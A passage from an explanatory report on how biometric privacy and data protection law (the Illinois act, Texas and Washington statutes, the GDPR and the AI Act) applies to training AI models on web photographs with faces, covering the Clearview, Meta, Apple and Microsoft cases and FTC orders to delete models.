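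As of December 2026, none of these changes is law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In the European Parliament, the political camps still disagreed widely in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*). The Parliament can't negotiate with the member states until it has adopted its position, which is due in February 2027.

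## Whether training is a scan of face geometry under US state law

In the United States, developers that train on web photographs face their greatest risk of private lawsuits under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. People can sue without proving that a violation harmed them, and damages add up quickly across millions of faces. The act does not mention AI training, so a claim depends on whether training amounts to a scan of face geometry.

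### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects a closed list of biometric identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes photographs, as well as physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. The Act also covers biometric information, which is anything based on an identifier and used to identify an individual, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". Biometric information does not include information derived from the excluded items.

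Before a private company collects either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The company may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even if the person consents.

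A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are higher. Until 2024, people could claim for every scan, so someone whose face a company had recklessly scanned in a thousand pictures could have asked for $5 million. An amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024 treats repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method as a single violation, so she could now recover only $5,000 in statutory damages for the collection. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, applied the amendment to older cases still pending, according to Cities 92.9, a radio station's news site.

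A developer that recklessly scanned the faces of a million Illinois residents could still owe $5 billion. The amendment limits recovery only for collection and disclosure, so plaintiffs may be able to seek separate damages for breaches of the other duties.

### How a plaintiff would argue that training breaks the act

Suppose the woman who posted the beach photograph lives in Chicago and sues a developer whose crawl collected it. Her argument would have three premises:

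1. By training a model on the photograph, the developer extracted the geometry of her face.
2. Extracting it was a scan of face geometry, so the developer collected a biometric identifier.
3. The developer gave her no written notice and had no written release from her.

She could easily prove the lack of consent. Posting a photograph on a blog is not a written release, and a release must come from the person pictured or her legal representative, so permission from a friend who reposted the picture would not help the developer. The developer also could not defend itself by saying that it has no relationship with her. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (Goldman, 2024) quotes a ruling on this point from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In Zellmer v. Meta, a lower court had been impressed by the practical impossibility of getting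 consent from everyone in every photograph uploaded to Facebook. The appeals court held that the only relevant question was whether Meta had collected the plaintiff's biometric data without his consent.

The developer might reply that the act excludes photographs, but this defence has failed when a company measured the faces in them. In a case brought by a Chicago man who had never used Shutterfly, an online photo service, the company argued that the act applied only to scans of people who were physically present. A judge rejected the argument (Fortune, 2017). The wording of the act supports the ruling. Its definition of biometric information excludes information derived from photographs, but it lists a scan of face geometry separately as an identifier and does not require the scan to be of a live face.

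### Whether training measures a face

Scanning a photograph does not necessarily mean scanning the face in it. The leading example is *Martell v. X Corp*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided in June 2024. Mark Martell had uploaded a photograph of himself to the social network X, which used Microsoft's PhotoDNA program to check it for nudity and similar content. PhotoDNA computes a hash of each picture and compares it with the hashes of others to find copies. Martell argued that hashing a picture with a face in it necessarily scans the face. The judge dismissed the case because a hash might represent only the picture as a whole, and Martell had alleged no facts to suggest otherwise.

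The judge compared the plaintiff's complaint with others that had survived motions to dismiss. Users of Google Photos had alleged that Google located each face and recorded its measurements in a template. In a suit against Clearview, the plaintiffs had described software that recorded the shape of the cheekbones and the distances between eyes, nose and ears. A plaintiff who sues over training therefore needs to explain what the developer's software measured.

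For a model like CLIP, the plaintiff could argue that the scan was either the photograph's embedding or the change the photograph made to the model's weights. The embedding describes the whole picture, so it is more like PhotoDNA's hash than a face template, although it can be enough to name a celebrity. The change to the weights is a weaker candidate because each photograph changes them only very slightly, and nobody can identify the part that came from one person's face.

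It is uncertain whether even software built to recognise faces scans their geometry. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by person, using faceprints of 128 numbers each. Apple asked Judge Nancy Rosenstengel to end a class action in southern Illinois over these faceprints before trial. On 30 September 2026 she mostly refused, leaving open as a question of fact whether the faceprints are scans of face geometry, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*. The question is hard because a neural network learns for itself which features distinguish people, and does not have to measure anything like the distance between the eyes.

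If Apple wins on this point, claims about general training will be very hard to sustain. Even if it loses, plaintiffs will have to show that a network trained to match pictures with captions does something similar to one trained to tell faces apart.

### Whether the data must identify someone

The act defines biometric information as information "used to identify an individual", but its definition of biometric identifiers lacks that phrase. Martell argued that a scan of face geometry therefore counts even if it identifies nobody. This reading is reasonable, since legislators could have put the condition in both definitions. The judge in *Martell* rejected it because the word "identifier" itself implies that the data can identify a person. He also asked how a company could notify someone and obtain her consent without knowing who she was.

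The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result four days later in Zellmer. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature computed a "face signature" for each suitable face in an uploaded photograph, including the faces of people without accounts, and compared it with those of users. Each signature existed for a fraction of a second. The plaintiff, Clayton Zellmer, who had no account, pointed out that a signature could predict someone's sex and age, and that Facebook recorded the coordinates of each face. The court answered that none of this identified him. The prediction of his sex was also wrong, since his signatures had matched him to a woman. The court's conclusion, quoted in MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'*, applied only "on the record before us", so another company's face templates could still qualify.

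Goldman, a law professor, criticises the court for confusing data that identify someone with data that "can be used to identify" someone. To identify a person without an account, Facebook could have combined their face signature with the caption a friend had typed under the photograph. If data count only when they identify a person on their own, very little qualifies, since even a fingerprint has to be compared with a file to identify anyone.

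The Apple case is closer to Goldman's approach. When Judge Rosenstengel certified it as a class action on 5 June 2026, she described the faceprints as numbers that distinguish faces "but do not associate a name with the face", in a passage that Cities 92.9 reproduces. She also noted that Apple knows its users' names and email addresses. She could resolve for the whole class at once whether Apple could identify people from faceprints "alone or in combination with users' personal information", but in September she left that question for trial.

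The plaintiffs estimate that up to 6.5 million people could belong to the class, which at $1,000 to $5,000 each would cost Apple between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion. Young (2026) reported in August, in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, that the Seventh Circuit had refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) lists three certified classes. The September ruling removed one whose claims rested only on cropped pictures of faces, so the final maximum may be lower.

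The difference between the two approaches matters for web data because image-text pairs come with captions. Under Goldman's reading of Zellmer, a developer could ignore the captions and ask only whether an embedding identifies the woman by itself. Under the approach in the Apple case, a court could consider the embedding together with her name in the caption and her blog's address. Those details would make her easy to identify, but she would still have to show that the embedding was a scan of her face.

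The rulings give fairly clear answers for some steps in a data pipeline and none for others:

| What the developer computes or keeps | Closest ruling | Probable position in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the whole picture | *Martell* | Not a scan of face geometry |
| The coordinates of a face | Zellmer | Not enough to identify anyone |
| A cropped picture of a face | Apple, September 2026 | Not covered |
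| A face template without a name | Apple, September 2026 | A question for trial |
| A general image embedding, or the model's weights | None directly on point | Undecided |

Face detection for blurring therefore carries less risk if the program only draws a box around each face. Some detectors also mark the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. These five points are probably too few to identify anyone, but a developer that stores them has a record of positions on a face, which is close to the statute's term "face geometry".

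### Who controls the data

The Seventh Circuit held on 7 August 2026 that a company breaks the act only if it has some control over the biometric data. The case, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (reproduced on FindLaw), concerned Samsung phones, which group pictures by person much as Apple's do. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the templates left users' phones, or that Samsung could read or change them. The court compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, an optical device that projects a scene onto paper, because the artist who traces the scene is the one who collects the likenesses.

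The court assumed, without deciding, that face templates are biometric identifiers. It therefore did not settle the dispute over identification, and the reasoning of Martell and Zellmer does not bind other judges in Illinois.

Apple is in a weaker position than Samsung because it synchronises faceprints with its own servers. Apple argued that end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading them, but Judge Rosenstengel held that encryption did not deprive it of control. Rijo reports that being able to lock, move or delete the data was enough to give Apple control. The judge left open whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on users' devices.

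A developer that trains a model in its own data centres cannot use Samsung's defence, because it controls whatever its programs extract. The defence is more useful to those who supply tools. If a customer downloads an open model and computes face templates on their own computer, the customer is the one collecting them. By the same reasoning, the curators of a dataset such as CommonPool are probably not responsible for templates that someone else computes from the pictures.

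### The Diversity in Faces suits

The act does not apply to conduct outside Illinois, which gives companies a strong defence when they use datasets assembled elsewhere. The main example concerns Diversity in Faces, a photograph dataset IBM released to help researchers make face recognition work better for women and people with darker skin. *Vance v Microsoft*, a 2022 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, explains how IBM built it.

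In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, published a dataset of about 100 million photographs that users had uploaded. IBM researchers in New York selected a million of them and measured the faces in ten ways, including distances and ratios between parts of the head, symmetry, skin colour, and predicted age and sex. IBM gave the resulting dataset free to researchers on condition that they did not use it to identify anyone. It contained at least 61 photographs by Steven Vance and 24 by Tim Janecyk, both from Illinois. Most of the people Janecyk photographed on the streets of Chicago were strangers to him, so they were even less likely than he was to learn about the dataset.

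Vance and Janecyk sued Microsoft because two people working for it had downloaded the dataset in February 2019. A contractor in Washington State was looking for pictures to test face recognition software with, and an intern in New York was studying how people judge the similarity of faces. Both looked at some of the photographs and found them unsuitable.

In 2021 the court let the claim over collection proceed because the complaint alleged every required element. It dismissed a claim that Microsoft had profited from the data, which the plaintiffs chose not to amend. In October 2022 it ruled for Microsoft on what remained. A claim succeeds only if the relevant events occurred "primarily and substantially in Illinois", and Microsoft's people had downloaded and reviewed the data elsewhere. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had taken and uploaded their photographs there, but the court found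 that insufficient. Encrypted fragments of the dataset might have been stored in a Chicago data centre, but the provision at issue regulates only the acquisition of data.

Unfortunately, the court never decided whether IBM's measurements were biometric identifiers. They are the most literal face geometry in any of these cases, but under Zellmer they might fall outside the act because nobody intended them to identify people. The court also did not need to rule on Microsoft's argument that web addresses, photographs and face coordinates are not identifiers. Google settled a parallel suit over the same dataset, which does not establish that it broke the law.

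The ruling in *Vance* best protects a developer that downloads a finished dataset in another state. The court contrasted Microsoft with companies that had "reached into Illinois". Facebook, Google and Shutterfly had scanned photographs that people in Illinois uploaded to their services, and Clearview was accused of collecting faces there and selling to hundreds of Illinois customers. A developer that runs its own crawler from Oregon falls in between, because it collects an Illinois resident's photograph directly but never deals with her and does all its processing outside Illinois. A social network that trains on its own users' pictures is much more like Facebook in the earlier cases.

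### Suits over generative models

The first suits against developers of generative models produced no ruling on whether training is a scan. In P.M. v. OpenAI, filed in California in June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs accused OpenAI of taking personal data from the internet to train its models, and included a claim under the Illinois act. They withdrew the case that September. The plaintiffs in Flora v. Prisma Labs, also from 2023, had used Lensa, an app that turns selfies into stylised portraits. The judge sent their dispute to arbitration because they had accepted terms that required it. A company that crawls the web could not require arbitration this way, since the people in its pictures have accepted no terms.

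Two newer cases against Meta are more ambitious. On 12 May 2026, seven Illinois journalists, audiobook narrators and podcasters sued Meta over the use of their voices. Their complaint, Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms* (2026), alleges that Meta extracted their voiceprints from recordings used to train speech models such as Voicebox and SeamlessM4T. It alleges that the voiceprints "are encoded in the parameters" of the models, rather than stored in a database from which Meta could delete them. The plaintiffs want Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. One of the seven, the podcaster Yohance Lacour, is also the named plaintiff in a case from the same month, and Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations about Apple's voice products. No court has yet tested the allegations in either case.

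The outcome matters for images because the statute lists voiceprints alongside scans of face geometry. If a court accepted that a speech model's weights contain the voiceprints of the people whose speech it was trained on, plaintiffs could make the same argument about faces and image models. The definition of biometric information would help them because it covers data in any converted form, but only if someone uses the data to identify an individual.

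The plaintiffs allege that Voicebox can imitate a voice after hearing two seconds of it, but this example counts against them. A model that needs a sample of the target's voice may have learned how voices vary in general, without keeping a usable voiceprint of each narrator. The plaintiffs could prove otherwise by showing that the model reproduces their voices from their names alone, or recognises them in new recordings.

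Courts may also be reluctant to decide such technical questions early. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* describes an older case about whether Meta collects voiceprints. A federal judge in California refused to rule for the company because the parties still disputed whether it had obtained an Illinois woman's recordings in a way that could identify her. California's federal courts must follow Zellmer, so Zellmer evidently does not end every case in which a company denies identifying anyone.

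In the second case, from September 2026, the plaintiffs accuse Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for NameTag, a facial recognition system intended for its glasses, according to Kimery (2026), *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*. Meta had not released NameTag when they sued. The complaint also covers Emu and Muse Image, two of Meta's image models. *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (The News International, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Meta harvested millions of photographs without consent. *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* (AV Club) reports that those suing over the glasses software include two parents and their children in Illinois and California.

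The allegations about NameTag fit the act much better than those about the image models. If Meta computed face templates from photographs of Illinois residents to train a recognition network, its conduct was close to what Google and Shutterfly were accused of. An image generator learns to produce pictures that match descriptions, which does not require it to tell one private person from another. A court could therefore allow the claim over NameTag and dismiss the rest.

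Meta asked the court in November to dismiss the case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes two of Meta's arguments.

One problem is that the plaintiffs cannot show that Meta used their particular photographs, and this will recur whenever a developer keeps its training data secret. Vance could count his 61 pictures because IBM's dataset was available to researchers. The identity inference test that Hintersdorf and colleagues devised might supply the evidence for a celebrity, but probably not for most private individuals. In the Samsung case, the Seventh Circuit acknowledged that technology companies know far more about their systems than their customers do, but still required the plaintiffs to make a plausible case before they could demand internal documents. Users of Facebook and Instagram can at least say that Meta holds their photographs, whereas the woman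 with the blog could not say the same of most developers.

Meta's other argument is that its financial services subsidiary exempts it from the act. The Illinois General Assembly excluded any "financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution" that is subject to certain federal privacy rules for finance. It is unclear whether the affiliate must also be subject to those rules. If not, a parent company could escape the act entirely by owning a small payments business. If so, Meta would have to show that the rules apply to the company that trains its models. The second reading seems more sensible, since the exemption would otherwise protect companies whose use of faces has nothing to do with finance. But Meta has a serious argument, because the text exempts whole companies, not just their financial data.

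### Photographs that users upload

People have also sued over pictures that they or others upload to AI products, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. These cases concern what a company does with a picture when someone uses the product, which may be unrelated to how it trained the model. A court could find that a chatbot scanned an uploaded face without deciding whether training on billions of pictures also scans the faces in them.

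Plaintiffs in such cases avoid several of the problems described above. They know which picture the company received, they can often show that they uploaded it in Illinois, and the software may have to locate parts of the face to work. In December 2025, the Seventh Circuit ruled that hundreds of thousands of people who had used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool could sue as a class, according to Maatman and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*. The court did not decide whether Amazon broke the act.

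Unlike a web crawler, the company can also ask the user for a written release before processing the picture, and its terms may require arbitration. Neither option helps with other people in the picture. If the passenger on the train uploads his photograph of a stranger, only the stranger could consent to a scan of her face.

### Texas and Washington

Texas has addressed AI training directly. Its biometric statute, section 503.001 of the Business and Commerce Code, protects nearly the same identifiers as the Illinois act, but refers to a "record" of face geometry rather than a "scan". Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

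The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act amended the statute, effective 1 January 2026. The new subsection (e) exempts training on, processing or storing biometric identifiers while developing or offering AI models. The exemption ends if someone uses or deploys a system to uniquely identify a specific individual. Under subsection (f), if a company captures an identifier for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemption, the usual possession and destruction rules and the penalties apply.

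An ordinary image generator is therefore exempt in Texas even if its training did extract face geometry. NameTag would not be exempt if Meta deployed it to tell wearers whom they were looking at. A chatbot is harder to classify because the exemption does not specify whose purpose counts. If the passenger persuades a general chatbot to name the stranger, they have arguably used it to identify a specific individual, even though its developer trained it to refuse. A court would probably look at the purpose for which the developer offers the system, because it would be harsh to remove the exemption for all of the developer's training over one customer's misuse. A developer that advertised the ability to name people could hardly rely on that reading.

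Under the same amendment, a company cannot treat a photograph's presence on the internet as proof that the person in it was informed and consented, unless that person made the photograph public. This protects other people in the beach picture but not the woman who posted it. The rule has no practical effect on most model developers because of the training exemption, but it matters for companies that build recognition systems.

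Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 could cover a clear portrait before anyone has computed a template from it. The Act mainly protects health data, but it counts biometric data as health data. It defines biometric data as data that come from measuring or technologically processing a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that identify the person, alone or in combination with other data. Its examples include images of a face from which someone could extract an identifier template. By contrast, Illinois excludes photographs, and the GDPR generally requires specific technical processing.

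The definition still requires that the data identify a consumer. An unnamed face in a crowd may not meet that requirement, while a portrait captioned with a full name meets it much more easily. The general exception for publicly available information gives developers limited help because it excludes biometric data that a business collects without consent. The law protects Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in the state, and "collect" includes processing. A developer that filters its crawl in a Washington data centre might therefore owe duties to people who have never visited the state.

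Washington's 2017 statute is far more favourable to developers because it excludes photographs and any data generated from them, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Under the 2023 act, individuals can sue through the state's consumer protection law, but they must prove an injury to their business or property. A private person whose holiday picture ended up in a training set would struggle to prove this, but a professional model who lost work to an image generator might have a better chance.

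## What regulators have penalised so far

As of December 2026, no authority appears to have brought a case under the AI Act's ban on face scraping or treated a general training crawl as collecting biometric data. The penalties so far come from older laws, and most concern Clearview AI, whose business is almost exactly what the ban describes.

### What Clearview collected

France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Clearview in *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), which describes the company's image collection in detail. Clearview collected every picture containing a face that a search engine or a logged-out visitor could reach. Its sources included social networks, staff pages on company websites, blogs and online videos. It did not filter out children, and it skipped only a few hundred addresses linked to popular adult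 sites.

Clearview had collected more than 20 billion images by the time of the French decision. The Dutch authority put the figure above 30 billion in 2024, and noyb says the company was claiming more than 60 billion by October 2025. Clearview indexed the pictures by face template, and the page addresses in its search results often led to the person's social media account or to an article about them.

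### The European fines

Five EU authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner have ruled against Clearview:

| Country | Date | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop scraping and processing; delete the data |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal | Stop collecting; delete the data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and processing; delete the data |
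| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop processing; delete the data |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations or face further penalties |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million. France fined Clearview a second time for ignoring the first decision, as DataGuidance (2022) and Compliance Week report. Clearview had already failed to answer a formal order and two reminders from the CNIL, and it sent nobody to the hearing. After one person complained in Austria, the authority there found that Clearview had broken the GDPR but ordered it to erase only that person's data, according to EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023).

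These decisions matter to model developers mainly because the same reasoning would cover a crawl like CommonPool's if the authorities objected to the scraping itself, but not if they objected to the templates.

The CNIL assessed the collection, the database and the search engine together because they served a single purpose, selling face searches. It also treated a face template as separate data from the photograph it was made from. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company could lawfully collect the same pictures for another purpose.

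The Italian order comes closer to a ban on collection. According to EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022), the Italian authority prohibited Clearview from any further web scraping of images and metadata concerning people in Italy, and separately prohibited further processing of the ordinary and biometric data in its system. The scraping ban covers a photograph before anyone has computed a template from it. But Clearview collected photographs only to make them searchable by face, so the ban is weak evidence of how Italy would treat a developer that computes no templates.

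According to the EDPB, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for processing personal data, and had separately violated the Article 9 prohibition on processing biometric data. The Article 6 finding is more worrying for model developers, who need a legal basis for photographs too.

There are two reasons to doubt that the Clearview decision would apply to model developers in the same way. First, the Library of Congress's *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) reports that the authority stressed that processing personal data was central to Clearview's service. A model developer can argue that it wants images of everything and that the faces in them are incidental. Second, the authority held that Clearview's business interests did not qualify as legitimate, but five months later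 the EU Court of Justice accepted in the Dutch tennis case that a commercial interest can. Clearview would probably still lose today, because its interests would be outweighed by those of billions of people who never expected to be in a face search engine. A model developer would have a better chance of passing that balancing test.

The authority also treated it as aggravating that Clearview's database included many children and that the company had carried on despite sanctions elsewhere in the EU. A developer that crawls the web without regard to age could face the same criticism about children's data.

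### Whether Clearview has paid

Clearview seems to have paid little or nothing in the EU. noyb says that the company ignored the EU decisions rather than challenging them in court, and that the authorities have found no way to enforce them. In response to the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told TNW (2024) that the company had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was "unenforceable".

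On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI with Austrian prosecutors (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The GDPR allows member states to add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. A criminal case can target managers personally and use EU-wide procedures, so Clearview's executives could be arrested if they travel to Europe.

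Large AI developers could not ignore a fine as easily as Clearview, because most of them have offices, customers and revenue in the EU that an authority can reach. The Clearview cases therefore show the limits of the GDPR against a company that stays away from Europe, but they are weak evidence of how well an authority could enforce a decision against OpenAI or Google.

### The UK dispute over jurisdiction

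Clearview did appeal in the UK, and in 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner, ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal considered its processing covered by an exclusion for activities beyond the scope of EU law.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that the exclusion covers only activities that member states have kept under their own control, and that a private company does not fall within it just by selling to governments. This holding and the tribunal's broad reading of "monitoring" gave the Commissioner jurisdiction. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified,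 so no UK court has yet ruled on whether the scraping was lawful.

Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It does not appear to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out three issues:

1. Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK?
2. If not, does its processing relate to monitoring by its customers?
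3. If it does, does Clearview escape the law because those customers are foreign states?

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a charity that intervened on the Commissioner's side, argues that only governments can claim immunity for government actions.

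The first two issues also matter to a foreign developer that crawls pictures of British people but offers no product in the UK. The CNIL decided the same point under the EU's version of the law. It quoted EDPB guidance that not all online collection or analysis of personal data counts as monitoring, and that the company's purpose and any later profiling are important. It found that Clearview did monitor people, because a search result combines someone's pictures with the pages around them, which amounts to a profile, and a customer who repeats the search later can see what has changed.

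A training set contains no such profile unless someone organises it by person. If the Court of Appeal accepts Clearview's arguments on both monitoring issues, it would be even harder to apply this part of the law to a general crawler. If the court rejects them, the developer could still argue that nobody uses its data to follow individuals.

### The American settlement

Clearview's largest potential liability in the United States came from private lawsuits that followed a New York Times exposé in January 2020. A federal judicial panel combined eleven of them in Chicago. The mediator said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so in 2023 the two sides agreed that the plaintiffs would receive a share of its future value.

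*In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion, describes the settlement terms. If Clearview were sold or listed on a stock exchange, the class would receive a payment equivalent to a 23 per cent stake. That stake was worth about $51.75 million in January 2024, when the company was worth about $225 million. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17 per cent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

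The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the settlement divided the money. People in Illinois would get ten shares each, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. If 100,000 people from Illinois, 300,000 from the other three states and a million from elsewhere shared $51.75 million, they would receive about $148, $74 and $15 each before legal fees. Every class representative who had endorsed these ratios lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated for the people who would get least.

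The court did not object in principle to paying the class with a stake in Clearview, although critics had argued that this would let victims profit as shareholders when the company invades more people's privacy. The court also did not object to the settlement letting Clearview continue its business. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois biometric act. The two sides can now negotiate again, but the class has received nothing under the settlement.

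Hamilton's comparison of the claims is more useful for judging a training crawl than the settlement. He considered the Illinois claims the strongest because the Illinois act specifically targets biometric data. People elsewhere relied on unjust enrichment, a general claim against those who profit unfairly at another's expense. Hamilton called that claim speculative, partly because Clearview had only scraped and analysed photographs that were already public. Someone whose photograph was used for training, but never turned into a face template, would have an unjust enrichment claim no stronger than those against Clearview, and probably weaker.

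### Alberta and the search engines

Canadian and Australian regulators ruled against Clearview in 2021. The Australian regulator told it to stop collecting images from people in the country and to destroy those it had, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). In Canada, Alberta's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting images, and the company challenged the order in court.

Canadian Lawyer reports that in May 2025 the Alberta Court of King's Bench upheld the finding that a reasonable person would not consider Clearview's purpose, mass surveillance through facial recognition, to be appropriate. But the court also agreed with Clearview that the province's privacy law restricted freedom of expression more than was justified.

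The law required consent to collect personal information unless it was "publicly available", a phrase the regulations defined so narrowly that it excluded almost everything on the internet. Clearview conceded that giving people some control over their information was an important aim. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the rule was a problem because it also applied to search engines such as Google, which collect public information to provide a useful service. The court struck out the restrictive examples in the definition, such as magazines. The remaining definition could include material that people deliberately publish online.

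The ruling separates two questions that Clearview's case had combined: whether a company needs consent to collect what people have made public, and whether its purpose is acceptable. A model developer running a general crawl could argue that it resembles Google on the first question and differs from Clearview on the second, since it wants to teach a model about pictures in general. Torys' *Clearview in the Alberta courts* (2025) concludes that mass scraping for facial recognition remains off limits despite the ruling.

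The comparison with search engines has the same weakness as under the GDPR, since removing a link is much easier than removing a photograph from a trained model. Sookman (2025) also reads the court as allowing search engines to use information that people publish about themselves, which would cover the blogger's own beach photograph but not her friend's copy. The ruling rests on Canada's constitution and is not binding in Europe.

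### PimEyes

PimEyes sells face searches to the general public, while Clearview now sells them only to government agencies and their contractors. Anyone can upload a picture of a stranger to PimEyes and receive links to pages with similar faces. PimEyes is the more obvious danger to the woman on the train, because the passenger can use it without being a police officer.

Regulators have done much less about PimEyes than about Clearview. In December 2022, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced proceedings against PimEyes after questioning the company about its use of biometric data, though opening proceedings is not a finding that it broke the law. PimEyes has moved between jurisdictions, which makes it harder to pursue. In *60 miliard tváří*, an article on both companies for the Czech site Lupa.cz, Vlačihová concludes that Europe's tools for enforcing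 the GDPR have so far performed badly against Clearview.

### Orders to delete models

The European orders required Clearview to delete pictures and templates. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered a company to delete models trained on photographs.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. From 2017 it offered to group users' pictures by the people in them, and told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they switched it on. For most users, the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also extracted faces from users' pictures, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop face recognition software that it sold to businesses. Under a settlement that the FTC made final in May 2021, the company had to delete three things:

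- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- face templates computed without users' express consent
- models and algorithms developed with users' photographs or videos

If a regulator imposed the third item on a multimodal model, the developer would have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove the influence of one group of photographs after training. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the models and algorithms it had built from the data.

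The order's legal basis limits its reach, however. The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving its own customers about face recognition and about deleting their pictures. A company that crawls blogs has made no promises to the people in the photographs, so the FTC would have to argue that the collection was unfair, which is harder to prove than a broken promise. A social network that trains on its users' pictures after telling them it would not is in a position much closer to Everalbum's.

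In March 2026 the FTC settled another case about promises to users, this time with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company Match. The agency had accused them of breaking OkCupid's privacy policy in 2014 by giving an outside developer of image-recognition AI access to nearly three million users' photographs. The settlement forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but imposed no fine. Although the FTC acted against the supplier in this case, a developer that buys photographs from a website should still check what the site told its users.

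### Penalties for an index and for collection alone

All the fines against Clearview, and most of the Illinois claims, concerned a searchable index of templates. In the largest American penalty over facial data, Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion because Facebook had computed templates from photographs that users uploaded. Meta had not scraped those photographs from other websites, which suggests that computing templates can cost a company more than scraping images.

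Regulators have acted less often and less severely against collection alone. The best example is from Brazil, although it concerned Meta's own platforms rather than a crawl of the open web. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's use of public posts, including photographs, to train AI models, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day. It objected to the legal basis, the lack of clear information for users and the risks to children. It lifted the suspension in August, after Meta agreed to inform users, make objecting easier and leave out minors' accounts. The authority never needed to decide whether the photographs were biometric data.

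This pattern supports, but does not prove, the view that a general crawl that creates no biometric templates falls outside the rules on biometrics. The absence of a penalty for a training crawl may partly reflect the order in which regulators have taken up cases. They had good reasons to start with Clearview, which advertised its ability to identify people, and cases against AI developers are harder to build because developers are secretive about their training data.

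### The ban's own record

Several reasons may explain why Article 5(1)(e) has not yet produced a case. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the act's provisions on fines did not apply until August. Data protection authorities already had powers over scraped faces and had been using those powers for years. Even noyb's October 2025 complaint relied on Austria's data protection law.

The ban may also not apply to Clearview at all. Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act does not cover a foreign company merely because it monitors people in the EU. If Mulcaire is right that Clearview has no customers in the EU, the company could keep adding European faces to its index in the United States without clearly breaking the ban. PimEyes would find that defence harder to use while people in the EU can buy its searches.

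## How developers remove or blur faces, and how well it works

A developer whose web crawl contains faces can remove the images that show them, blur or cover the faces, or leave the images unchanged. A crawl keeps faces unless someone adds a filter. Removing images and blurring faces both rely on face-detection software, and any face the software misses stays in the training data.

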